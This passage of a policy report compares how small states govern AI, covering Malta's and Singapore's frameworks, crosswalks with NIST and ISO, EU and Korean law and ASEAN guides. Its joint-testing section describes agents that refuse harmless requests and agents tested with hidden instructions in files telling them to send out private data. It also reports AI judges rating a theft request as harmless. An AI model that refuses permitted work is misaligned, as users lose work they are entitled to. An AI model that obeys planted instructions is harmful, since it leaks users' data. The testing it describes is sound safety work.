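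The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026) recognises an AI pilot for utilities at Malta's environment ministry. The mark is at the sandbox level and lasts for a year, so it is not a certificate. The sandbox is small, with ten active applications in 2025. Two applicants joined that year and three participants finished.

Weak demand may have been the main problem. MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop* reported that 70% of cryptocurrency firms had given up on getting a licence. The financial regulator issued the licences, not the technology authority. But cryptocurrency firms were among the few businesses required to have the authority's audits, so the scheme probably lost many of its most likely customers when they left. For an ordinary software company, a Maltese certificate was useful only if buyers asked for it, and buyers abroad had little reason to know it existed.

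Malta was also short of skilled people. The authority's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told BusinessNow.mt that the right skills were "very difficult to find" and that Malta, as a small country, had too few people with skills in AI and blockchain.

Brincat said in Malta Business Weekly's *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that nearby EU countries had asked Malta to share its experience. Such requests are slightly stronger evidence of influence than a citation, but none of those countries is known to have copied the certificate. Some of Malta's technical ideas resemble later advice. For example, Ellul and colleagues discussed software that keeps an AI system within set limits regardless of what it has learned, and IMDA now recommends such limits for agents. Engineers were using the technique before either government wrote about it, so the similarity is not evidence of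 Maltese influence.

### Malta and Estonia inside the European Union

EU law overrides national law in Malta and Estonia and already sets binding requirements for AI, so neither country can choose, as Singapore has, to rely on guidance for uses that the EU regulates. They can still decide which agency enforces the rules, how to help companies follow them, how to run sandboxes and how to build public services such as digital identity.

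Malta published all the national laws it needed to put the AI Act into effect in 2025, before any other EU country, according to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. The authority, which began by promoting a voluntary certificate, now supervises all AI systems in Malta except those for law enforcement and can impose penalties. It also runs a helpdesk and offers companies a tool for checking whether they comply.

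EU membership also gives Malta a form of influence that Singapore lacks. Several member states asked the authority to explain its sandbox, and it presented the sandbox to the EU's AI Board, where national regulators meet. It then contributed to a group drafting common rules for AI sandboxes, so a country of about half a million people helped write rules for the whole EU. The authority does not identify which of its suggestions were kept, and every other member state could contribute too.

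Estonia's reputation comes mainly from digital government. Its residents have had state-issued digital identities for more than twenty years. Finland and Iceland also use its X-Road software, which lets separate government databases exchange information securely. Those governments could adopt X-Road without accepting any Estonian view about regulation, because it was working software that solved a problem they had. X-Road is a closer precedent for Singapore's testing kits than for its guidance, although X-Road does not govern AI agents.

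The EU now also sets common rules for digital identity. Member states are building digital wallets that people can use to prove who they are in other EU countries, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority is responsible for Malta's. The wallets may later help an agent prove whom it is acting for, a problem IMDA's framework treats as unsolved. A small member state that connects agents to its wallet early could offer the others a tested design, though it cannot set the legal requirements alone.

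### The AI Playbook for Small States

Singapore and Rwanda announced the Playbook in May 2024 (The New Times, Rwanda) and launched it at a United Nations event in New York on 22 September. IMDA compiled it with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation. They had consulted members of the Digital Forum of Small States since the beginning of the year (Human Resources Online). Singapore convenes the forum, which started in 2022 (allAfrica).

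The law firm Rajah & Tann describes the Playbook as an anthology of best practices from the forum's members. It covers how to develop AI with little money, data or expertise, as well as AI safety and AI's effects on society. Officials can see what governments with similar problems have tried, but they do not get a model law to copy. The lack of a model law probably made the Playbook easier for a varied group of countries to support. It also makes any influence hard to trace, because officials can borrow a general idea without copying the wording.

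No government is known to have based a law or policy on the Playbook, though officials may have used it without saying so. *Rwanda, Singapore Launch 'AI Playbook' for Small States* (Quenum, 2024) reports that Rwanda adopted its national AI policy in 2023, before the Playbook's launch. The Playbook therefore could not have inspired that policy, though Rwanda's experience could inform the Playbook.

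The International Science Council (2026) cites the Playbook in a study of how countries are preparing for AI. The same passage wrongly dates Singapore's framework for generative AI to 2019, when IMDA had published only its general framework, so the council may not have read Singapore's documents closely.

The Playbook also appeared 16 months before Singapore's agent framework. A new edition with members' experiences of agents would be more useful to officials now, particularly if it included failed projects. Singapore could also easily find out whether the Playbook has had any effect by asking members which parts they have used, as PCPD does with organisations in Hong Kong.

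### What separates the more influential cases

Administrative capacity is the most obvious difference between Singapore and Malta. Singapore can revise a framework within months while also developing testing kits, accrediting testers and drafting international standards. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority had 44 employees in 2025, after growing by more than a third in a year, and they handled cybersecurity, data sharing, blockchain and digital skills as well as AI. Hong Kong's regulator can check 60 organisations because it already has staff and powers for enforcing privacy law.

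Multinational companies probably also help spread a small jurisdiction's standards. Singapore and Hong Kong host large foreign firms, whereas Malta's certification depended heavily on young cryptocurrency businesses, which could not take its standard to other countries if they closed or gave up on their licences.

The same Maltese authority had different results with different instruments, so capacity cannot be the whole explanation. No other jurisdiction is known to have copied its certificate, but its sandbox reached a group drafting EU rules. This seems to be mainly because the EU had already decided to regulate sandboxes and needed examples, and Malta had both an example and a seat in the group. Similarly, Singapore took its device label to ISO when several countries were developing their own labels. Diplomatic reach therefore matters most when other governments are already looking for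 a solution.

The evidence on funding is less clear, but continuing to work on the same instrument may matter more than the size of the budget. Singapore kept its device label going for the five years it took to become an international standard. If it had cut the budget after two years, it would have had nothing to propose. But money does not guarantee influence. The Emirates can afford an ambitious programme, yet its practical guide is useful mainly to Arabic-speaking officials. Malta devoted €2.5 million to AI in 2025, long after its original certificate had failed to spread.

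These cases are too few to prove what causes influence, and they are not a random sample. This report includes Singapore because it is prominent, and the others partly because they published documents that outsiders can find. It would miss a small state whose framework disappeared unnoticed, even if that state had capable officials, foreign companies and plenty of money. These conditions also tend to occur together, since rich, well-connected places can usually afford good regulators and attract multinationals. That makes it hard to separate their effects.

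Other jurisdictions have had since 2018 to imitate Malta, while Hong Kong and the Emirates published their agent documents only in 2026. It may be too early to draw conclusions from those documents' lack of visible influence.

A better study would start with every small jurisdiction that had published an AI framework by a set date, such as 2022. Researchers would record each one's staff, budget, foreign companies and memberships at that date before looking at what happened next. They could then search later laws and standards for distinctive wording from each framework. If several well-resourced jurisdictions had no influence, the apparent explanation for Singapore's success would be much less convincing.

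## How do voluntary frameworks fit with binding AI laws?

A company that follows Singapore's guidance on AI agents becomes subject to binding AI laws when it uses the same agent in the European Union or South Korea. It can reuse much of its paperwork, since regulators in most places want to see risk assessments, test results and logs. But neither the EU nor South Korea is known to accept Singapore's framework in place of its own law. Singapore connects its frameworks to foreign ones mainly through crosswalks, which show how the requirements of two frameworks correspond, but a crosswalk has never made a Singaporean framework an accepted substitute for foreign law.

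### How a crosswalk works

Singapore's first crosswalk links AI Verify, the country's 2022 testing kit, to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Both are voluntary. NIST groups its advice into four functions, which contain 19 categories. "Govern" covers a company's policies and responsibilities, "Map" the setting in which it uses AI, "Measure" testing, and "Manage" dealing with the risks it finds.

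IMDA and NIST put these categories in the left-hand column of a table. They then compared the two frameworks in detail and listed the matching AI Verify items on the right, according to FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. One row of the result, which NIST (2023) published that October, concerns suppliers:

| NIST category | Matching AI Verify items |
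|---|---|
| Govern 6: policies and procedures for risks and benefits from other companies' products, such as software and data, and from the wider supply chain | Transparency 1.1.2; Reproducibility 3.13; Safety 4.4 and 4.5; Data Governance 8.1 to 8.4; Accountability 9.5 |

An employer that bought its recruitment agent from a supplier would need policies of this kind. If it has already completed AI Verify, it can reuse its answers to these items for NIST's framework. A number with three parts, such as 1.1.2, refers to a single process, while a shorter one, such as 4.4, covers every process under that heading. The same item can appear in several rows. The row doesn't show whether the nine items are enough to satisfy Govern 6, or which matters most.

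In June 2024, Singapore added a mapping between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI that auditors can certify companies against. This mapping, AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk*, is coarser than the one with NIST. For example, one row puts seven ISO controls, from system requirements to event logs, beside a long list of AI Verify items, so a company that needs evidence about its logs has to work out which items are relevant. The mapping also leaves out the standard's main clauses on running a management system, so completing AI Verify would not be enough to earn a certificate.

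The third crosswalk, from May 2025, covers NIST's generative AI profile, which adapts the agency's framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST (2025) pairs each of more than 200 suggested actions with at least one AI Verify item. The pairing is less precise than it looks, because one item, Accountability 9.10.1, appears beside 19 actions, and a company that has completed it has probably not done all 19.

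Crosswalks also go out of date. In the 2023 table, all three rows about suppliers pointed to Accountability 9.5. In the 2025 table, the accountability item for supplier-related actions is usually 9.7.1, which suggests that IMDA renumbered its checklist when it extended AI Verify to generative AI. A company that used the old table with the new checklist could easily look up the wrong item.

Singapore's agent framework seems to have no official crosswalk. IMDA did not include one in version 1.5. In June 2026, NIST's public list, *Crosswalk Documents*, included both of IMDA's AI Verify mappings but none for the agent framework. Companies that want to compare IMDA's advice on tool permissions or approval checkpoints with foreign rules therefore have to do it themselves.

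### Three meanings of "interoperable"

When the first crosswalk came out, Singapore announced that it and the US had made their frameworks "interoperable" and that companies would spend less on compliance (MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023)). "Interoperable" can mean that two countries share a vocabulary, that companies can reuse evidence, or that one country legally recognises the other's checks.

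Crosswalks provide a shared vocabulary, which is useful because terms such as "deployer" can mean different things in different jurisdictions. For IMDA, a deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to use, whether it built the agent or bought it. EU law uses the word in much the same way, but a company that builds its own agent is also a "provider", with many more duties. In South Korea, a deployer is a business that offers products or services using another developer's AI, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. An employer that buys an agent to hire its own staff is therefore a deployer in Singapore and the EU, but may not be one in South Korea. The three crosswalks don't help with this word because none of them covers a statute.

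Crosswalks help somewhat with reusing evidence. IMDA and NIST did not map AI Verify's technical tests, since NIST has no testing software to match them with, but FPF points out that companies can still use the results. For example, NIST suggests measuring how a system's performance varies between groups, and AI Verify's fairness test produces such figures. The crosswalk helps the company find the evidence, but the customer or regulator who receives it decides whether it is good enough.

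Legal recognition means that one country's authority treats a check under another country's scheme as compliance with its own law. Britain does this for Singapore's device label, under an agreement between the two governments. No crosswalk has this effect. The two with NIST could not, because NIST's framework is voluntary and the US government has no legal duty to waive. NIST also does not endorse the frameworks on its list, or promise that either side of a crosswalk fully covers the other. The savings Singapore announced therefore apply only to companies whose customers or head offices want them to follow both frameworks.

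NIST's list also includes mappings to Japan's guidelines for business and a South Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI. A company could use NIST's framework as a common reference for voluntary guidance in all three Asian countries, but it would still have to check South Korea's statute.

### The EU and South Korean statutes

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. An annex lists high-risk uses, including employment. The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them by 16 months.

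| Date | Law | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | AI Basic Act takes effect, with most fines deferred |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Most remaining rules apply, except those for high-risk AI |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Bans on AI-made sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images apply |
| January 2027 | South Korea | Grace period ends, unless the government extends it |
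| 2 December 2027 | EU | High-risk duties start for listed uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | High-risk duties start for AI built into regulated products |

Enforcement of the rules that already apply can begin once each member state has set up its supervisory authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). EU lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties mainly because many of these authorities were late and the technical standards, which explain how to meet the duties in practice, were still not ready. Singapore, by contrast, has written tests without passing a law.

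South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar category, "high-impact" AI. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, includes hiring in this category and notes that companies must assess whether their own systems qualify. Companies whose systems qualify need a risk management plan, ways to explain the system's results, human oversight and records, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters. They must also tell users in advance that they use AI. Large foreign companies without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative, for instance if they have at least a million daily users in the country.

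South Korea's government has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious harm such as a death. In December 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation asked it to extend the delay because the detailed criteria were still unsettled, and small companies and start-ups also felt unprepared (김, 2026, *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"…중소·스타트업도 "준비 안 됐다"*).

| | Singapore's agent framework | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
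|---|---|---|---|
| Is recruitment high-risk? | The company decides | Yes, with narrow exceptions | It is a listed field, but the company must check whether its system qualifies |
| Human oversight | Recommended | Compulsory from December 2027 | Compulsory for high-impact AI |
| Maximum fine | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching high-risk duties | 30 million won, about US$20,000 |

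Korea's maximum fine, as reported by Park (2026), is so low that a large company might worry more about bad publicity than about paying it.

A statute does not necessarily settle the questions that agents raise. In November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the Korean act for leaving it unclear who owes which duties. Kang also said there were too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating people when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Korea's ministry has published guidelines on several of the act's duties, including how to decide whether a system is high-impact. So companies there also depend on guidance to find out what they should do, but they can be fined for breaching the act.

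### The recruitment agent in Singapore and the EU

Suppose the employer with the recruitment agent opens an office in Dublin and wants to use the same agent there. It bought the agent from a supplier in Singapore. The AI Act applies to any supplier that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows. Under the Act, the supplier is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

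If both companies followed IMDA's advice carefully, they already have many of the records they need.

| Record from Singapore | How it helps in the EU | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Starting point for the supplier's risk management | Risks to fundamental rights, with updates for as long as the agent is on sale |
| Test results and logs | Evidence of accuracy, robustness and security | Tests with EU applicants, documents and languages, on the version sold there |
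| Logs of the agent's actions | Evidence of what it did for each candidate | Storage for at least six months |
| Approval records and override rates | Evidence of human oversight | Proof that reviewers have the training and authority to overrule the agent |
| Supplier's description of the agent | Draft of the instructions that the supplier must provide | Details the Act requires, such as accuracy levels and known risks |
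| Notice to applicants | Draft of the notice to candidates in Dublin | Notice to the employer's own staff where the agent affects them |

Some of these records would need little change. Workday, a software company that contributed a case study to IMDA's framework, gives users of its recruitment agent a factsheet on what the agent can and cannot do. For example, it cannot make hiring decisions. A European employer would need much of the same information. Tests of security controls should also transfer well. In another case study, the testing firm Knovel logged in to a property company's agent through seven accounts with different permissions and tried to extract information each user was not supposed to see. An employer could run the same test with recruiters' accounts in Singapore and Dublin.

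Tests of the rankings are less useful in other countries. An agent that does well in 300 tests with Singaporean CVs may still misjudge a German apprenticeship or a gap for Finnish military service. The supplier would have to test such cases separately, even if the software is identical.

Bias tests also raise a legal problem. To find out whether the agent disadvantages an ethnic group, the employer needs to know candidates' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The EU's amendment lets providers and deployers use such data to detect bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access. This last condition appears to rule out sending the data to an outside testing firm, even one that Singapore has accredited. The firm could instead help design the test and let the employer run it.

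From December 2027, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a new high-risk system on the EU market. Suppliers of recruitment systems do this themselves, by checking the system against the AI Act. Of the uses on the high-risk list, only biometrics, such as facial recognition, can require an assessment by an outside body. After the assessment, the supplier signs a declaration that the system complies and is legally responsible for that compliance.

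Because the supplier assesses itself, it can include a report from an accredited Singaporean tester in its file even if no one in Europe recognises the accreditation. The report would be useful evidence but carry no special legal weight. If the agent used biometrics and needed an outside assessor, the tester could not carry out the assessment unless an EU authority had also designated it for that work.

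If a supplier follows an official EU standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. AI Verify and IMDA's framework do not have this status, and neither do the EU's own codes of practice on AI. Singapore's methods could gain it indirectly if European standards bodies adopted them.

The supplier must also enter the agent in an EU database before selling it. A private employer that only uses the agent does not have to register, but a public authority does. IMDA recommends that companies keep a register of their agents, but this is an internal record with a different purpose.

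IMDA's advice to divide work among several narrow agents could reduce duties under EU law. An agent that only books interviews may pose too little risk to count as high-risk, while one that ranks candidates would still count. The supplier would still have to document why it considers the booking agent exempt and register it, though with less information than a high-risk agent would need.

The supplier has other duties that nothing in Singapore prepares it for, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities. It also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the agent after sale. The amendment allows small and medium-sized companies a simpler quality system and requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027. The employer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and tell candidates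 it is being used. Rejected candidates can ask what role the agent played in the decision. The agent's score and stated reasons would help the employer answer, but may not accurately explain the result.

If an agent is lawfully on the EU market before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, its supplier can keep selling the same type without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. This exemption is more useful for a product whose design rarely changes, such as a medical scanner, than for an agent whose supplier replaces the language model every few months. The amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change. IMDA treats a new model as important enough for a full internal review, and a supplier's record of those reviews could help an EU authority decide when the exemption ended.

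The Dublin office still has legal obligations during the postponement. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, and equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring. The employer also has to support its staff in learning about AI, although the amendment no longer requires it to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

### Voluntary guidance as evidence of reasonable care

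A company may also have to defend its use of an agent in an ordinary lawsuit, in Singapore or elsewhere. To win a negligence claim, a person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them a loss. A voluntary framework is most relevant to whether the company took reasonable care.

Courts usually treat guidance and industry practice as evidence but reach their own conclusions. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The decision does not bind courts in Singapore, but a judge there could reason the same way about an employer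 that let its AI agent send rejections without approval because its competitors did.

The agent framework can help either side of a claim. An employer that followed the framework can show that it thought about the risks and took precautions that a government agency recommends. If the employer ignored the framework, the claimant can cite it to argue that the danger was well known and that a practical safeguard existed. The employer could reply that IMDA only asks companies to "consider" most steps, which makes it hard to prove that leaving one out was unreasonable.

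Detailed records are likely to matter more than a general claim to follow the framework. Suppose the employer's policy requires a recruiter to approve every rejection, but the log shows that the recruiter spent five seconds on each of 380 approvals. The log would be the claimant's best evidence. This gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, though a company with no records would struggle to prove that its recruiters had checked anything.

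A rejected candidate has a difficult case even with good evidence of carelessness. They would probably have to show that a careful employer might have hired them, and they have lost only the chance of a job. A voluntary framework may therefore be more useful as evidence in a contract dispute between the employer and its supplier. If the contract requires the supplier to use reasonable skill and care, the employer can point to IMDA's advice on access limits and testing. But writing the specific controls into the contract would be safer than arguing later about what "reasonable" meant.

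Singapore's courts have already dealt with automated contracts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), software had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades, arguing they were a mistake. The Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software and decided the exchange had no right to cancel. Notes from an agent's design and testing could be important evidence in a similar dispute. But the software in that case followed fixed rules, while an agent built on a language model may do something its developer never considered.

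Lawmakers can also decide in advance how much protection a voluntary framework gives. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A company that uses AI Verify could cite the May 2025 crosswalk, although a court might doubt that one checklist item proves the company took 19 different actions. Singapore has no general AI statute to contain such a defence, and the EU's AI Act does not offer one for following foreign guidance. However, European authorities can consider the precautions a company took when setting a fine.

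## Have other governments and standards bodies adopted Singapore's approach?

The clearest case of adoption abroad is a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional bloc that includes Singapore. In it, ASEAN copied part of Singapore's 2020 AI framework almost word for word, but the copied text covers older kinds of AI. On agents, Singapore has mostly worked alongside other governments, and no foreign law is known to require what its agent framework recommends.

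The table grades each case by the strongest kind of influence the evidence supports. "Joint work" means that Singapore helped produce the result. This shows that others were willing to cooperate, but not that they adopted Singapore's ideas.

| Case | Grade | Subject | Singapore's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide, 2024 | Copied text and structure | Traditional AI | Source of the text |
| Expanded ASEAN guide, 2025 | Copied structure, probably | Generative AI | Probable source |
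| Joint testing exercise, 2025 | Joint work | Agents | Led one of two strands |
| International guidance on evaluation, 2026 | Citation | Language models | Member of the network that wrote it |
| Draft standard ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Joint work so far | Generative AI | Proposer |
| Agreements with standards bodies, 2026 | Promise of joint work | AI in general | Signatory |
| Singapore Consensus report on agents, 2026 | Joint work and citation | Agents | Organiser |
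| Foreign agencies' own advice | No traceable influence | Agents | None known |

### ASEAN's guides

IMDA, acting as Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) under privacy law, published the second edition of the country's original framework in January 2020. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (PDPC, 2020) covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations management and communication with stakeholders. ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) uses the same four headings in the same order, with nearly identical descriptions. It also repeats a grammatical error from Singapore's text, offering a method "to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite".

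Singapore had renamed two of these areas for the second edition, published in 2020. "Customer Relationship Management", for example, became "Stakeholder interaction and communication". ASEAN uses the new names, so its drafters must have worked from that edition or from something that copied it. Their footnotes cite Singapore's framework and its self-assessment guide. According to National Law Review, ASEAN also adapted its risk assessment template from Singapore's. Two of ASEAN's six case studies come from Singapore's government.

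Other parts of the guide have different origins. ASEAN sets out seven principles, compared with Singapore's two, and says it consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's ethics guidelines. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists further sources, including strategies from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. The 2020 edition of Singapore's text incorporated feedback from the country's work with expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD, so some of what ASEAN took from Singapore may have originated with those bodies.

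The guide is voluntary, and ASEAN encourages national authorities to refer to it when they make policy. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* concluded that the guide's effect would depend on how closely member states referred to it. No member state is known to have made the copied sections compulsory.

A year later, ASEAN (2025) published an expanded guide for generative AI with nine policy recommendations. Baker McKenzie's *Launch of Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* found them generally similar to Singapore's 2024 framework on the same subject, which also has nine areas. Both documents end with safety research and AI for the public good. The match is too close to be a coincidence, though similar headings are weaker evidence of borrowing than copied sentences would be.

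Singapore also has unusual influence over what ASEAN writes. The bloc set up a working group on AI governance in March 2024 and expanded its role in January 2025. Singapore's IMDA chairs the group, whose tasks include regional frameworks, safety and standards, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*. So when ASEAN adopts an idea from Singapore, it may be following the group's chair. The other members still had to agree to publish the guides, which therefore have wider backing than if Singapore had issued them alone.

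ASEAN is not known to have issued guidance specifically on agents. In January 2026, its digital ministers called for more consistent AI policies and joint work on safety, led by the same working group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*. Malaysia has championed a separate ASEAN AI Safety Network. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* reports that the existing guides will inform the network's work, which would bring Singapore's wording into a project led by another country.

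Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. Jasmin Lau told parliament in November 2026 that the government intends to strengthen the region's skills in AI governance and testing, AsiaOne reported. The plans include adopting international standards and common testing tools for agents. If other ASEAN governments used Singapore's testing kit on agents in their own public services, that would be much better evidence of influence than another guide. They would first need tests in their own languages, which Singapore has found difficult to produce.

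### Testing agents with other governments

That experience comes from a network of government bodies that study how to test advanced AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members agreed to focus on the science of measurement and renamed the network to match, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

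In July 2025, the network published its third joint testing exercise and its first on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity. The United States is not among the nine participants the paper lists, although the cybersecurity team used software from a US government centre.

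Singapore's strand covered three kinds of situation:

| Situation | Example | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | Refuse |
| The user's request is harmless, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in a file or website | Read a file that tells the agent to send out private data | Ignore the hidden instruction |
| The request is harmless but unclear or risky | Send information to a contact who shares a name with someone else | Ask which person the user means |

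The researchers adapted most of the 156 tasks from public collections, and Kenya contributed new ones on fraud. They then translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also had to translate the simulated tools, such as a fake email service. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could not find that person. None of the tests was in Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese.

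Singapore used Project Moonshot to give the tasks to two agents, one running on a large commercial model and the other on a smaller model that anyone can download. People who knew the languages then read what each agent had done and decided whether it passed.

The agent with the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversations, even the lowest pass rate for any category was higher than the best result for agents. Pass rates were slightly higher in English than in the other languages overall, but this varied with the model and the type of risk.

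An agent could also fail a task by refusing a harmless request or, in some cases, by being unable to work the tools, so these figures do not mean that the agents did something dangerous in more than half the tasks. Each agent attempted each task only once per language, and with 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. The researchers put more weight on what they learned about methods than on these figures.

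The Farsi results show why a pass rate can mislead. One agent resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at following instructions in Farsi. It also left more of the harmful tasks half finished because its tools failed. The Canadian team that analysed these results expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. A government that tested agents in a less common language and saw good results could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

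Singapore also used two other language models as judges and compared their verdicts with the human ones. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the human ones on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models' verdicts were usually more lenient. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. A company that relies on an AI judge to score an agent's tests should check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

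In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two agents on hacking puzzles under varying conditions. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The researchers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such mistakes make an agent look less capable than it is, which could be a serious problem when testing its ability to hack.

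### What changed after the joint tests

The participants improved their methods from one exercise to the next. For the agent tests, they used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human reviewers to avoid influencing them. Singapore later ran a smaller test with South Korea on whether agents leak data during routine work. The test used 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*. The design fits the larger exercise's advice to make tasks more realistic, though neither country has to apply the lessons to companies.

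The first good-practice guide from the network, now known as NAAIMES, is a better test of Singapore's influence. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), completed in July, refers testers to IMDA's January 2026 starter kit for advice on choosing measures and using AI judges. It also recommends Moonshot alongside Inspect, a British tool. But the network built the guide mainly on a draft from NIST, with Singapore's work as a supplement, and left tests of agents out of its scope.

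Singapore's approach to testing may next influence the network's guidance on agents. After the members met in Seoul in 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that future guides would pay particular attention to agents. For the same meeting, Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, as IMDA had already done in its 2025 pilot with companies. If the network's guide to agents takes the same approach and credits that work, the network will have adopted Singapore's ideas as well as cited them. No participant is known to have changed its binding rules because of the joint tests.

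### Standards bodies

Singapore's proposed international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, could outlast any of this guidance. If the final version keeps the methods from Singapore's testing kits, it will be a clear case of a standards body copying Singapore's text, but experts from other countries can still rewrite the draft. The standard also addresses generative AI in general, and it would miss much of what agents do if it covered only a system's answers.

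In 2026, Singapore's standards agency, Enterprise Singapore, signed a memorandum with the British Standards Institution, Standards Australia, the Standards Council of Canada and the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards. According to TechNode Global, they want to set standards fast enough to keep up with AI development. Singapore calls this work "pre-standardisation", which means trying to shape norms before formal rules exist. It signed a separate agreement with the American National Standards Institute to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and other new technologies. It also signed agreements with Vietnam and Indonesia to build expertise in the region.

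These agreements seem to commit the signatories to very little. TechNode Global describes plans to cooperate, but no duty to adopt a particular text, vote for a Singaporean proposal or accept test results from Singapore. The bodies that signed are not AI regulators. ANSI is a private organisation and cannot commit the US government. Singapore's agreement with Britain on device labels is much stronger, because a company can use it to meet a legal duty.

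The agreements may still help at ISO, where the British, Korean, Australian, Canadian and American bodies represent their countries. Singapore's drafts will have a better chance of approval if it can settle disagreements with these bodies early. A joint proposal on agents that the other bodies sponsor and defend would be the best sign of success, since each of them could have signed a memorandum out of politeness.

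Singapore is also trying to influence technical systems directly. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox whether the internet's Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could also help identify AI agents. These companies run much of the internet's infrastructure, so if they built such a feature into their services, it could spread without any government adopting a framework, much as Estonia's X-Road software did.

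### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's most visible success has been in bringing people together. It hosted a meeting of AI researchers in April 2025, and in May more than a hundred experts published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research grouped into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse.

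The contributors to the 2026 edition included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Few governments could persuade these companies' employees to write a report together while the United States and China compete over AI. But they took part as individuals, so their employers made no commitments. The text describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

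The experts probably found it easier to agree because they left out politics. Yang notes in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* that the 2025 edition excluded research on AI policy. She considers this a drawback because culture and politics shape what people mean by "safety" and "risk", and argues that countries also need to agree on ethical principles. Countries can support the same research into controlling AI but disagree about what counts as safe. For instance, a Chinese and an American researcher may agree on how to test whether an agent obeys an order to stop, but not on who should be able to give that order.

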